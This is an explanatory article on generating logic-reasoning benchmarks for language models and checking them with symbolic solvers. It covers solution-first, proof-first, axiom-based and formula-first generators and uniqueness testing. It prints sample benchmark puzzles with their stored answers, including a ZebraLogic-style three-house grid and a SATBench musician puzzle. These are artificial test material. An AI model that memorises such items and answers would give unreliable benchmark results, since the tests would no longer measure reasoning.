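# Generating and checking reasoning benchmarks with logic templates and symbolic solvers

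## What is a solver-checked benchmark question?

A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Programs called generators produce many of the benchmarks that test logical reasoning in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A generator samples a logical structure, fills in templates to turn that structure into English, and stores an answer. A template is a fixed pattern with slots, so one template can yield thousands of questions. A solver, a program that works by exact search or proof, then computes or confirms the answer. The solver checks the logic of the question but not whether the English sentences carry the same meaning.

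### A puzzle with three houses

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 logic grid puzzles, the type that many people know as zebra puzzles or Einstein's riddle. One of the small ones goes as follows. Three houses stand in a row, with the numbers 1 to 3 from left to right. Their occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold. One of them drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening, one each. There are six clues:

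1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. The milk drinker is Eric.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly left of the milk drinker.
5. The water drinker is Arnold.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

Ignoring the clues, three names can go into three houses in 3! = 6 orders, and the same holds for the drinks and the hobbies. That makes (3!)³ = 216 arrangements. For N houses and M attributes the number is (N!)ᴹ, and it grows very fast: the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Of the 216 arrangements in the small puzzle, exactly one satisfies all six clues, which a solver can prove:

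| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

### The four parts of a question

The solver reads the *symbolic form*, the question written as formulas. Lin and colleagues use one variable for each attribute of each house, which gives nine variables in this puzzle. For example, x(Name, 1) stands for the name of the person in house 1. Clue 1 is x(Name, 1) ≠ Arnold. Clue 2 is x(Name, k) = Eric exactly when x(Drink, k) = milk, for every house k. Further formulas require each name, drink and hobby to appear in exactly one house.

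The paper's formula for clue 4 is that for every house k except the last, if x(Hobby, k) = cooking, then x(Drink, k+1) = milk. This formula alone permits a cook in house 3, the last house, because it doesn't constrain that house's hobby. A footnote adds the missing condition that the last house cannot be to the left of any other. People reading the English clue assume this without noticing, but a solver must be given it as a formula.

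The *rendering* is the text that the tested model reads. ZebraLogic has sentence templates for each type of clue, and putting "cooking" and "milk" into the slots of a "directly left" template produces clue 4. Besides the clues, the model gets a description of the houses, a different puzzle with its solution as an example, and an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read easily.

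The *stored answer* is the grid in the table. ZebraLogic's generator produces the answer first by filling a grid at random, then searches for clues from which that grid can be deduced. Other generators generate the premises first and compute what follows from them.

The last part is the *scorer*, the code that grades the model's reply. Lin and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every cell of the grid is right, and they report the share of correct cells separately. A model that swaps the hobbies of houses 1 and 3 gets seven of the nine cells right but receives no credit for the puzzle.

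Comparing a reply with one stored answer is fair only when there is one right answer, and a plan or a mathematical proof can usually take many correct forms. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) present *Reasoning Core*, a collection of 50 generators. It keeps a single standard answer for training where that suits the task, but its scorers execute a proposed plan, compile a proposed proof and ignore the order of items in a set. The researchers also audited other people's collections and found mismatches among the formulas, the text, the stored answers and the scorers. They conclude that generated data is not correct by construction, which is a good reason to judge these four parts of a benchmark separately.

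### Entailment and satisfiability

A premise is a statement that the reader has to accept as true when answering the question. A constraint is a condition that an arrangement either meets or breaks. Each clue in the house puzzle is a premise for the model and a constraint for the solver.

Premises *entail* a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which the premises are all true. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three premises: either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark; if relics are artifacts, fertilizers contain phosphorus; and if dogs can bark, fertilizers contain phosphorus. The question is whether these premises entail that fertilizers contain phosphorus. Let p stand for the claim about relics, q for the one about dogs and r for the one about fertilizers. The premises are then "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". Each letter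 can be true or false, so there are eight possible situations. The premises are all true in three of them, and r is true in all three, so the premises entail r whether or not dogs can actually bark.

JustLogic questions have three possible answers. "True" means that the premises entail the statement, "false" that they entail its negation, and "uncertain" that they entail neither. This is the *open-world* convention. Under the *closed-world* convention, anything that the premises do not prove counts as false. The same premises and question can therefore have different correct answers under the two conventions, so benchmark designers have to choose one and tell the model which.

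A set of constraints is *satisfiable* if at least one situation meets all of them, and *unsatisfiable* if none does. The six clues are satisfiable, as the table shows. Adding the claim that Peter drinks milk makes them unsatisfiable, because clue 2 assigns the milk to Eric.

Premises entail a statement exactly when the premises and the statement's negation are unsatisfiable together. To check whether the clues entail that Eric lives in house 3, a program adds "Eric does not live in house 3" to the clues and searches for an arrangement that satisfies them all. It finds none, so the clues entail that Eric lives in house 3. Telling "false" from "uncertain" takes a second search, with the statement itself added instead of its negation. If both searches find an arrangement, the statement is uncertain.

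### What the solvers take in and return

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula whose variables can only be true or false. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several simple conditions to hold. The solver either returns values that make the whole formula true or reports that none exist. A puzzle about houses and drinks must first be translated into true-or-false variables. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how models yield when pushed towards a false answer, uses one variable for each combination of value and house in its own house puzzles. With this encoding, the three-house puzzle has 9 × 3 = 27 variables. Clue 1 becomes "not Arnold-1". Clue 4 becomes three clauses: "not cooking-1, or milk-2", "not cooking-2, or milk-3", and "not cooking-3", which is the condition from the footnote.

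A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver accepts richer formulas, with whole numbers, arithmetic and equations. It returns satisfying values, "unsatisfiable", or "unknown" if it cannot determine whether the formula is satisfiable. The puzzle now needs only nine whole numbers between 1 and 3, each giving the house for one name, drink or hobby. Clue 4 becomes milk = cooking + 1. The special rule about house 3 is no longer needed because a cook there would put the milk in house 4, which does not exist. Lin and colleagues use Z3, a popular SMT solver, to gauge how hard their puzzles are, and a SAT solver to test whether the clues still determine a single grid.

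Constraint solvers do a similar job on variables with few possible values, often by eliminating impossible values step by step. Such a program can find errors that people miss. *SymStep* (2026) tests models on fourteen grid puzzles. In the first version of the set, two puzzles had two valid solutions each, and this was discovered only when the solver checked them.

A theorem prover takes premises and a conjecture and searches for a proof that the conjecture follows from the premises. It typically works in first-order logic, which can express "every cat is a carnivore" without a list of all the cats. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026), an earlier paper on the collection of the same name, uses the provers Vampire and E to check its logic questions. If the prover finds a proof, the conjecture follows. If it finds none, it can sometimes show that the conjecture does not follow,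 but no algorithm can settle every first-order question, and the prover may run until its time limit without reaching an answer. A generator that stored "uncertain" whenever the prover ran out of time would store some wrong answers.

### Why researchers generate their questions

Language models learn from web text, so a benchmark published on the web can end up in their training data, and a model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. A generator can produce a new test after the model's training has ended. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) promise in *REASONING GYM*, a library of over 100 generators, that no two questions are identical, which seems too strong for question types with few variants. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *SynLogic*, arguing that overlap with existing benchmarks is very unlikely, and they found no identical questions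 when they checked their data. Even when the questions are new, a model can still learn the generator's recurring patterns.

Computed answers also save the cost of annotators and can be more reliable. In *CLUTRR*, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out family relations from short stories. Crowd workers under time pressure got only 40 to 50% right when the answer depended on more than three facts. Trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right, but few projects can pay for that at scale.

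Generating questions also gives researchers control over their structure, which a collection of exam questions does not. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, recorded how many inference steps each of their questions requires, so they could train one copy of the language model RoBERTa on questions of at most one step and another on questions of at most three. They then tested both copies on five-step questions. The first scored 12.3% and the second 97.6%.

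Models can also answer some exam questions from general knowledge, without using the premises. Chen and colleagues removed the premises from LogiQA 2.0, a multiple-choice set that draws on the Chinese civil service exam, and a model still answered 52.1% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A generator can avoid much of this problem by pairing sentences at random, as JustLogic does, or by using invented subject matter.

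### From bAbI to the generators of 2026

The older datasets are no longer useful for testing strong models, but current generators still use most of their ideas. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, released bAbI, twenty tasks set in a simulated world where characters walk around and pick things up. The program read each answer from the state of the simulation and recorded which sentences supported it. CLUTRR, in 2019, generated a random family tree, chose a relation to ask about, worked backwards to facts that imply it, and assembled the story from a set of 6,016 paraphrases written by crowd workers. Researchers still use CLUTRR. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a system that received the stories as graphs and missed only nine, all of them short. In those nine, the benchmark's own rules derive two different relations. Clark and colleagues'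 RuleTaker generator (2020) started from up to 16 random facts and 9 random rules and derived everything that followed from them. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) later compared the RuleTaker language with separate SAT and SMT versions to verify its logic. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, added the answer "Unknown" and a list of all proofs, and regenerated the RuleTaker theories because a few of the originals could have more than one valid set of truth values. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA to examine the reasoning itself. Each question has a single proof and very plain grammar, so a program can parse a model's written steps back into logic and check them one at a time.

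Later work covered more kinds of logic and used language models to help write the questions. *LogicBench* (2024) covers 25 patterns of inference and uses GPT-3.5 to reword template sentences as short stories. In 2025, ZebraLogic was still used only to test models, but SynLogic, which has 35 tasks, and Reasoning Gym were intended mainly for training. In training, the scorer's verdict becomes the reward for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a faulty scorer can reinforce the wrong behaviour as well as mismeasure the model. The two Reasoning Core papers of 2026 moved away from fixed puzzles. Their planning generator, for example, creates the rules of the world along with the problem. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates twelve kinds of task about defeasible arguments, whose conclusions can be overturned by stronger counterarguments, and discards any candidate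 that fails a structural test or a check by its symbolic engine. Other recent generators listed in *SAT-RL* (2026) include SATBench, which uses a language model to turn random SAT formulas into puzzles, Enigmata, which has 36 families of puzzle, and HardcoreLogic, which concentrates on rarer games.

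## How does a program generate the questions?

Every generator produces premises, a question and an answer, but generators differ in which they produce first. The order determines which properties of a question hold by construction and which a solver still has to check.

### Starting from the solution

ZebraLogic's generator begins with the finished grid. Lin and colleagues gave it 25 attributes, such as drinks, pets and phone models, with at least six possible values each. For each puzzle, it picks some of the attributes, always including names, and fills the grid at random. It then lists every true clue that fits one of its clue types. Some types place a value in a house or rule a house out. Others relate two values: they are in the same house, they are in neighbouring houses, they have one or two houses between them, or one is directly left or somewhere to the left of the other.

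Even for the three-house puzzle in the first section, this list contains 108 true clues, of which the finished puzzle uses six. The puzzle has nine values, so nine clues place a value in its house and 18 rule out a wrong house. Another nine clues put two values in the same house. There are 18 clues that put one value directly left of another, and the same pairs yield 18 clues about neighbours. Another 27 clues put one value somewhere to the left of another, and nine put exactly one house between two values. The total doesn't include "right" clues that only restate "left" clues.

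Every clue on the list is true of the grid by construction, so at least one solution exists and no solver has to confirm it. Nine of the clues state the answer, so the full list allows only one solution but is useless as a puzzle. The program therefore removes clues. Any removal could allow a second solution, so a solver has to check that the remaining clues still allow only one.

### Starting from a proof

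Questions about entailment need premises from which something follows. JustLogic's generator gets them by building a proof backwards from its conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave it seven argument forms, which are standard patterns of valid reasoning:

| Argument form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | if p then q; p | q |
| Modus tollens | if p then q; not q | not p |
| Hypothetical syllogism | if p then q; if q then r | if p then r |
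| Disjunctive syllogism | p or q; not p | q |
| Reductio ad absurdum | if p then q; if p then not q | not p |
| Constructive dilemma | p or q; if p then r; if q then s | r or s |
| Disjunction elimination | p or q; if p then r; if q then r | r |

The earlier example about relics, dogs and fertilizers is a disjunction elimination.

The program first picks a final conclusion. This is a plain statement with probability 0.8, and an "if ... then" or an "either ... or" statement with probability 0.1 each. With probability 0.3, the program also negates it. It then picks one of the argument forms that can produce a conclusion of this shape. Until the number of argument forms reaches the requested proof size, the program takes some of the premises and supports each with its own argument.

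A proof of size 2 takes two rounds:

1. The program picks c as the conclusion and disjunctive syllogism as the form. The premises are now "b or c" and "not b".
2. It decides to support "not b" and picks modus ponens. The new premises are "if a then not b" and "a".

The program gives the tested model "b or c", "if a then not b" and "a", but withholds "not b", which the model has to derive to reach c. The stored answer is "true" if the question is about c and "false" if it is about "not c". For an "uncertain" question, the program asks about a different sentence on the same topic as c. In bigger proofs, the program can expand several premises in the same round, so the longest chain can be shorter than the proof size. Only 21 of the 1,000 proofs of size 7 are a single chain of seven steps.

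Each step is valid by construction, so the premises entail the conclusion. The proof does not guarantee an "uncertain" answer in the same way. That answer depends on the queried sentence being absent from the argument, which the program checks by comparing sentences, ignoring spacing and final punctuation. Chen and colleagues also audited all 7,000 questions with truth tables, which go through every combination of true and false. They found no invalid steps. They report 27,000 steps in total, but their counts for the seven forms add up to 28,000, which is the number in 1,000 proofs of each size from 1 to 7. However, the stored answer disagreed with the truth table on 28 questions.

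In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) also work backwards, but they use a theorem prover instead of a fixed stock of arguments. Their program, ProverGen, gives the goal f₃ a truth value, say "true", and samples a formula that connects it to new facts, such as "if f₁ and f₂, then f₃". The prover Prover9 then finds which truth values of f₁ and f₂ would support the goal, and in this example both must be true. The new facts become goals in turn, and the process repeats until the proof has enough steps.

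In one published example, the goal is to prove that Sawyer is a successful dancer. By one rule, he is successful if he has good dance skills and charisma. His charisma is a premise. By another rule, if he performs, he either has good dance skills or is a musician, but not both. Sawyer performs, so he has good dance skills if he is not a musician. He is not a musician because he is a poet, and another premise makes him a musician or a poet but not both. Qi and colleagues prefer working backward from the goal because facts picked at the start may not fit together, as with a Sawyer who is a poet, comes from Mars and is a large, fluffy Maine Coon cat.

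ProverGen then adds distractors. Some are about another subject, such as "Alice is a poet". Others are related to the proof but can't be used to complete it. In Sawyer's case, one rule is that everyone who practises waltz or masters tango, but not both, has good dance skills. However, there is no premise about whether Sawyer does either.

Adding a distractor to the premises cannot invalidate an existing proof, but it can make a new one possible. The distractor could turn an "uncertain" answer into "true", or it could contradict the other premises, in which case any conclusion would follow. ProverGen therefore runs Prover9 again on the full set of premises, including the distractors.

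*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) uses distractors that look even more like the real premises. The program may put F alone next to "F and G", or "if F and G, then H" next to "if F then H". Each distractor follows from the premise it resembles, so adding it cannot make anything new provable.

### Starting from axioms

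A program can also derive whatever follows from a set of axioms and decide later what to ask about. Quesnel and Sileo (2025) do this in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*. They take axioms for algebra, fields, geometry, set theory and topology from TPTP, a library of axioms and problems for theorem provers, and run the prover E on them without giving it anything to prove. E applies its inference rules to the axioms, then to the results, and so on, a procedure called saturation.

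Suppose the axioms are "if a then b", "if b then c" and "if c then d". Combining neighbouring axioms gives "if a then c" and "if b then d". Combining either of these with the remaining axiom gives "if a then d", and after that nothing new appears. With real mathematical axioms, the number of consequences grows very quickly, so the program stops at a time limit.

E records every derived statement together with the statements it came from. Many of the results are trivial, redundant or unwieldy, so a second program, AGInTRater, scores them for interest. It penalises long and complicated formulas. It favours statements that link symbols which rarely occur together in the axioms, and statements from which a large share of interesting results are derived. Quesnel and Sileo keep the highest-scoring statements. They describe the scores as heuristic and do not claim that the scores match human judgements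 of interest.

If E works correctly, every statement it derives follows from the axioms. True-or-false questions also need cases where the statement does not follow. To get these, the program alters the premises of a theorem from E's records by adding, removing or replacing premises. The question is whether the altered premises still entail the theorem.

The changed premises may well still prove the theorem. In the small example, E might have derived "if a then d" from "if a then c" and "if c then d". The theorem still follows if both premises are replaced with "if a then b" and "if b then d". The program therefore cannot infer the answer from what it changed, so it runs a different prover, Vampire, on each case. The answers are certain except where Vampire runs out of time.

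In another task, the program shuffles the statements of a whole proof in which every derived statement has exactly two parents, and the tested model has to name the parents. Vampire checks each proposed step. The score is the share of steps that are sound, so a model can get credit for a valid derivation that differs from E's.

### Starting from a random formula

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can determine if a puzzle has a solution, whereas every ZebraLogic puzzle is known in advance to have one. A program samples a formula with between 4 and 50 clauses, and a SAT solver determines whether it is satisfiable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then writes a story that gives every variable a meaning.

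One of their stories is about three musicians, Alice, Bob and Carol, who each decide whether to play jazz, rock, both or neither. This gives six true-or-false variables. Four clauses from the paper become these conditions:

1. Carol plays rock.
2. Bob does not play jazz, or Alice plays jazz.
3. Alice does not play jazz.
4. Carol does not play rock, or Bob plays jazz.

The conditions cannot all be true. Since Carol plays rock, condition 4 requires Bob to play jazz. Condition 2 then requires Alice to play jazz too, which condition 3 forbids. Most of the 2,100 puzzles are much longer, with an average of 21 clauses and 555 words.

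A program that starts from the formula doesn't need to build in a solution, because either result from the solver makes a usable question. However, the solver checks only the formula, and the story could differ from it, for example by suggesting extra constraints. The formula treats its variables as independent, but a reader might assume that each musician plays only one kind of music. Wei and colleagues therefore tell the tested model that the scenario adds no rules and that choices are independent unless a condition links them.

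The researchers also run two automatic checks on the conditions. In one, GPT-4o compares each condition with the clause it came from. In the other, a language model translates the conditions back into a formula, and a SAT solver tests whether the new formula is satisfiable. They discard the puzzle if the result differs from the original formula's.

The second check is fairly weak because it compares only the verdicts, not the formulas. If condition 4 had "and" instead of "or", it would require Carol not to play rock, which directly contradicts condition 1. The puzzle would be different and much easier, but it would still pass because it would still be unsatisfiable.

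### Starting from an existing puzzle

In *PuzzleClone*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with existing puzzles. They collected candidates from mathematics competitions, logic books, blogs and other benchmarks, and had a language model pick those with parts a program could replace. After reviewing and extending these by hand, they had 86 seed puzzles. Z3 can solve 72 of them, and the other 14 rely on formulas or ordinary code.

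For each seed, a person writes a specification of what can vary and what must stay the same. In one seed about students who buy food, the number of students, the number of foods and all the names can vary. The unknowns are whether each student bought each food. Every copy of the puzzle includes the condition that each student bought at least one kind of food. The other conditions come from patterns, each with a formula template for Z3 and a text template for the reader. The program fills both templates with the same randomly chosen students and foods, and Z3 then solves the formulas.

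People write the specifications, so the specifications can contain mistakes. To catch these, a script puts the original puzzle's values back into the specification and checks that it gives the puzzle's known answer. This checks only one set of values, so it can miss some mistakes. Suppose a seed has four students and four foods, and its specification uses the number of students in a formula where it should use the number of foods. The seed would still give the right answer, and the mistake would show only in copies where the two numbers differ.

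Even with a correct specification, many random draws produce contradictory conditions. Xiong and colleagues found that this happens more often as the puzzles get more complex, so hard puzzles end up rare in the collection. They recommend choosing a solution first and building the conditions around it, much as ZebraLogic does. The writer of the specification also has to keep the conditions from revealing the answer. In a puzzle about the order of products, for example, a condition could state the position of the product that the question asks about. The specification can include a test that the answer is unique, but this is optional, so the method does not guarantee uniqueness.

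The number of distinct copies is limited too. Xiong and colleagues generated 1,000 copies of each of 86 seeds and removed those that were logically the same apart from details such as names. This left 83,657 of the 86,000 copies, and one puzzle about exams accounted for 678 of the repeats. In a separate trial, they drew 100,000 copies of a puzzle about vases from a narrow range of values and got only about 3,300 different ones. Generating more copies also doesn't add to the 86 puzzle ideas they are based on.

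### Turning formulas into sentences

Quesnel and Sileo leave their questions in formal notation, which avoids any risk of mistranslation but tests models only on formulas. The other generators have to produce text, and the simplest way is to fill a few fixed sentence templates from a short list of words. The 2020 RuleTaker generator, for instance, had a vocabulary of at most 100 words. Morishita and colleagues worry that a model always given "if F then G" in the same wording will learn to react to the wording. Their program therefore has dozens of templates for a formula, including "F leads to G" and "F results in G", and a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. The text it generates is meant for training models, but the same concern applies to tests.

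JustLogic combines templates with ready-made sentences. Chen and colleagues take the sentences from GenericsKB-Best, a database of about a million general statements, and put them into 50 templates: 16 for plain statements, 15 for negations, 11 for "if ... then" and 8 for "either ... or". With its letters replaced, the proof of size 2 could read as follows:

- It is a fact that either relics are artifacts or fertilizers contain phosphorus.
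- Once we know that doors are solids, we also know that the claim that relics are artifacts does not reflect reality.
- The claim that doors are solids holds true.

If the program combines its templates freely, it can word these three premises in 8 × 11 × 15 × 16 = 21,120 ways without changing the sentences inside them. JustLogic has a vocabulary of 10,557 words, compared with 101 for ProofWriter and 4,351 for FOLIO, a set of logic questions written by people. The prose is stilted, but it does not seem to confuse models much. Chen and colleagues found that JustLogic's text was about as hard for two language models to predict as FOLIO's.

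Replacing letters with real sentences can introduce conflicts that are absent from the formulas. The solver treats a, b and c as independent, so each can be true or false regardless of the others. If the program drew "doors are solids" and "doors are liquids", a reader would see that they conflict. This should be rare with a million sentences to draw from, but comparing sentences as strings of characters cannot rule it out.

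The templates can also make a question test reading as well as reasoning. In one question, the premise "Some people mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly" meant that the belief was false. GPT-4o replied that the premise only reports a belief and leaves open whether it is true. That was wrong, because "mistakenly" makes the sentence a denial, but the error was in reading the premise rather than in reasoning from it.

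ProverGen uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the text of each question. The model receives a name and a keyword and writes a background story of up to 150 words. It then chooses a meaning for each fact in the proof, such as "poet" or "musician", and writes the sentences. For each rule, it writes a general version and one about the main character, and uses the general version only if it agrees with common sense. In one example, "Everyone is either a musician or a poet" fails this test, so the rule applies only to the main character, Sawyer. Qi and colleagues used ProverGen to build ProverQA, a benchmark of 1,500 questions divided equally among proofs of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–9 steps.

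The result reads far more naturally than JustLogic but is less exact. In the puzzle about Sawyer, one rule uses "skilled at dancing" and another uses "good dance skills". The proof works only if these are the same property. Most readers will assume they are, but a very literal reader could reasonably answer "uncertain", and the scorer would mark that wrong.

Fixed templates are easier to trust because people only need to check them once. Someone can read JustLogic's 50 templates in a few minutes and then know how the program words every statement in all 7,000 questions, apart from the sentences it inserts. SATBench contains roughly 43,000 conditions, and a language model wrote each one separately, so checking one reveals little about the others. When Wei and colleagues checked a sample of 100 puzzles by hand, they found that GPT-4o had assigned meanings to the variables correctly in all of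 them, but its translation of clauses was 97% accurate, with errors such as a stray "not" in an "if ... then" sentence.

Qi and colleagues read 60 of their questions, found no translation errors and concluded that the error rate is probably below 2%. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because even if 5% of the questions were faulty, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. Their automatic check of the wording does little to help, since it tests only whether the right names and properties appear in a sentence and would miss a misplaced "not". Chen and colleagues considered using a language model to write JustLogic's text but decided against it because they found such models too prone to ignoring instructions, making things up and producing invalid logic.

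PuzzleClone lets a person rewrite the text templates in a specification, for instance to translate a puzzle from Chinese into English or move it to a new setting, without changing the formulas or the chosen values. The program can then produce every copy of that puzzle in the new wording, and a person only has to check one new set of templates.

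## How does a solver show that there is exactly one answer?

A program can show that a puzzle has a solution by producing one, but to show that there is no other, it has to rule out every remaining possibility. How much it has to rule out depends on the question.

### Unique solutions and unique answers

A puzzle has a *unique solution* if exactly one complete arrangement satisfies all its constraints. A question has a *unique answer* if every solution gives the same answer to it, even if the solutions differ elsewhere. The three-house puzzle illustrates the difference if the solver receives clue 4 exactly as Lin and colleagues print it, without the footnote that keeps the cook out of house 3. Four arrangements then satisfy the formulas:

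| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eric, milk, gardening | Arnold, water, photography | Peter, tea, cooking |
| B | Eric, milk, gardening | Peter, tea, photography | Arnold, water, cooking |
| C | Peter, tea, gardening | Arnold, water, photography | Eric, milk, cooking |
| D | Peter, tea, gardening | Arnold, water, cooking | Eric, milk, photography |

The gardener lives in house 1 in all four solutions, so "What is the hobby of the person in house 1?" has a unique answer, but the answer to "Who lives in house 1?" could be Eric or Peter. ZebraLogic's scorer checks the whole grid, so each puzzle needs a unique solution.

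Szomiu and Groza (2021), in *A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference*, record whether a puzzle entails each possible basic fact, contradicts it or leaves it ambiguous, and they check these labels with theorem provers. Their puzzles include zebra puzzles and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. In the house puzzle, 27 statements each place a value in a house. With the complete clue 4, the clues entail nine of these statements and contradict the other 18. Without the footnote, they entail one, contradict eight and leave 18 open.

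### Searching for a second solution

The standard test for a unique solution has three steps:

1. Ask the solver for a solution, s.
2. Add the constraint "not s", which requires at least one cell to differ from s.
3. Run the solver again. If it proves that no solution exists, s is unique.

With the complete clue 4, the solver returns arrangement D. In the true-or-false encoding from the first section, "not s" is a single clause that starts "not Peter-1, or not tea-1, or not gardening-1" and continues the same way for the other six cells.

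The second search then fails. The cook cannot live in house 1, because the milk would then be in house 2, which clue 6 forbids. The cook cannot live in house 3, so the cook is in house 2 and the milk is in house 3, with Eric. Arnold, who drinks water, is not in house 1, so he is in house 2. That leaves house 1 for Peter and the tea. The photographer is not in house 1 and the cook is in house 2, so the photographer is in house 3 and the gardener is in house 1. All nine cells match s, so this assignment violates the new constraint.

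Without the footnote, the second search would succeed. If the program kept excluding each solution it found, the fifth search would fail, showing that there are four solutions. Two searches are enough to test uniqueness, and a generator that starts from a finished grid needs only one because it already has the solution s. Even so, some released generators omit the test.

To test for a unique answer, the program excludes the answer instead of the whole solution. It adds "the gardener does not live in house 1" and searches again. This is the entailment test from the first section.

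Elimination can also prove uniqueness. In the puzzle E2-Jobs from *SymStep*, Adam, Beth and Chris each have a different drink (tea, coffee or water) and a different job (doctor, teacher or engineer). Adam drinks tea, the doctor drinks coffee, Beth is not the engineer, Chris is not the doctor and Adam is not the teacher. Since Adam drinks tea, he is not the doctor, so he must be the engineer. Chris must then be the teacher, and Beth the doctor. Beth therefore drinks coffee, and Chris drinks water. Each elimination follows from the clues, so no other solution exists. If the eliminations had stalled, the puzzle might have had several solutions, or a single one that takes trial and error to find, and only a full search could distinguish these cases.

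The SymStep researchers wrote their puzzles by hand, and their uniqueness check caught two, E3-Sport and M2-Nationals, that had a second solution. Their scorer requires an exact match with the stored grid, so it would have marked a model wrong for finding the other solution. They say the check runs their elimination program on the stored solution. Presumably the program starts from the clues, because a full grid has one value in every cell whether or not the clues determine it.

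### How hard the second search can be

A program can settle any finite puzzle by trying every arrangement. This is easy with 216 arrangements, but the largest ZebraLogic puzzles have 1.4 × 10¹⁷, which would take more than four years to try at a billion per second. Solvers skip most arrangements by abandoning a partial one as soon as it breaks a constraint, but the worst-case running time of every known method still grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Lin and colleagues note that solving their type of puzzle is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

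One might hope that having s makes the second search easier. Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, study this as the Another Solution Problem: given a puzzle and a solution s, find a solution other than s. In general, s does not help, as a small construction shows. Take any formula F with variables x₁ to xₙ, add a variable z, and build a new formula:

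G = (z and x₁ and ... and xₙ) or (not z and F)

G has one obvious solution, in which every variable is true. In any other solution, z is false and F is true, so finding a second solution of G is as hard as finding a first solution of F.

To prove the same for a type of puzzle, researchers translate other problems into it in a way that matches solutions one to one. A puzzle type is ASP-complete if every search problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it in this way. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) states that finding another solution to such a puzzle is therefore NP-complete, however many are already known. Deciding whether there is exactly one solution combines two questions, whether a solution exists and whether there is no second one. Problems that combine questions in this way form a class called DP. *Satisfiability Parsimoniously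 Reduces to the Tantrix(TM) Rotation Puzzle Problem* (2007) proves that the uniqueness question for a tile-rotating puzzle is among the hardest in DP, using translations that involve random choices.

The difficulty also depends on what counts as a solution. Glaßer and Godau show that for typical NP problems it depends only on this, not on the underlying problem. As an extreme case, suppose a solution to the house puzzle included a coin toss that no clue mentions. Turning the coin over would then give a second solution. A solver's encoding can accidentally contain a free variable like this, so "not s" should refer only to the cells of the grid.

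Benchmark puzzles are usually small enough for a solver to finish the uniqueness test, but a generator that removes clues has to repeat the test after every removal. Shahid and Rothe (2026) consider this too slow to run on demand, so *ClassicLogic*, which generates Sudoku and three other number puzzles, does it in advance to build a library of templates. The generator removes a clue only if a full solver still finds exactly one solution and a second solver, limited to strategies of the intended difficulty, can still solve the puzzle. A faster program later puts new numbers into a template and rotates or reflects the result.

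Changing the numbers in a template can change how many solutions it has, although rotating it can't. A copy with new numbers may therefore not have a unique solution even if the template does. In Kakuro, for example, the digits in a block must differ and add up to a given total. Two cells with a total of 3 must contain 1 and 2, whereas two cells with a total of 5 could contain 1 and 4 or 2 and 3.

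### The four outcomes

For a question with the answers "true", "false" and "uncertain", the two searches from the first section have four possible outcomes:

| Premises plus the statement | Premises plus its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | true |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | false |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | uncertain |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | contradictory premises: reject the question |

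In the last row, the premises contradict each other, so they entail every statement. For example, if "Peter drinks milk" is added to the six clues, no arrangement satisfies them all. The premises then entail both that Arnold lives in house 1 and that he doesn't, because there is no arrangement that could be a counterexample to either statement. A generator that ran only the second search would therefore store "true" for any statement.

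The same problem can affect programs that answer questions. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), a language model proposes an answer with a proof, and a program translates the text into formulas. If the model answers "uncertain", a prover tries to prove the statement, and it tries the negation only if that fails. If the formulas contradict each other, the first attempt would succeed given enough time, and the answer would change to "true".

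Contradictions seem to be rare in premises that people write. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation* (2024) found none in 1,000 random items from e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. However, the researchers' own program can create them when it simplifies premises by replacing some facts with "true". For example, it can turn "x₁ and not x₂" into the contradiction "x₁ and not true". The researchers therefore discard any example in which both searches are unsatisfiable. Discarding such examples is even more important when a generator combines premises at random.

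### When the search for a proof fails

The table works for finite puzzles because every search eventually ends. First-order logic sets no limit on the number of individuals, and a prover may search forever for a proof that does not exist. Failing to prove either the statement or its negation therefore does not show that the answer is "uncertain". Showing that requires one situation in which the premises and the statement are all true, and another in which the premises are true but the statement is false.

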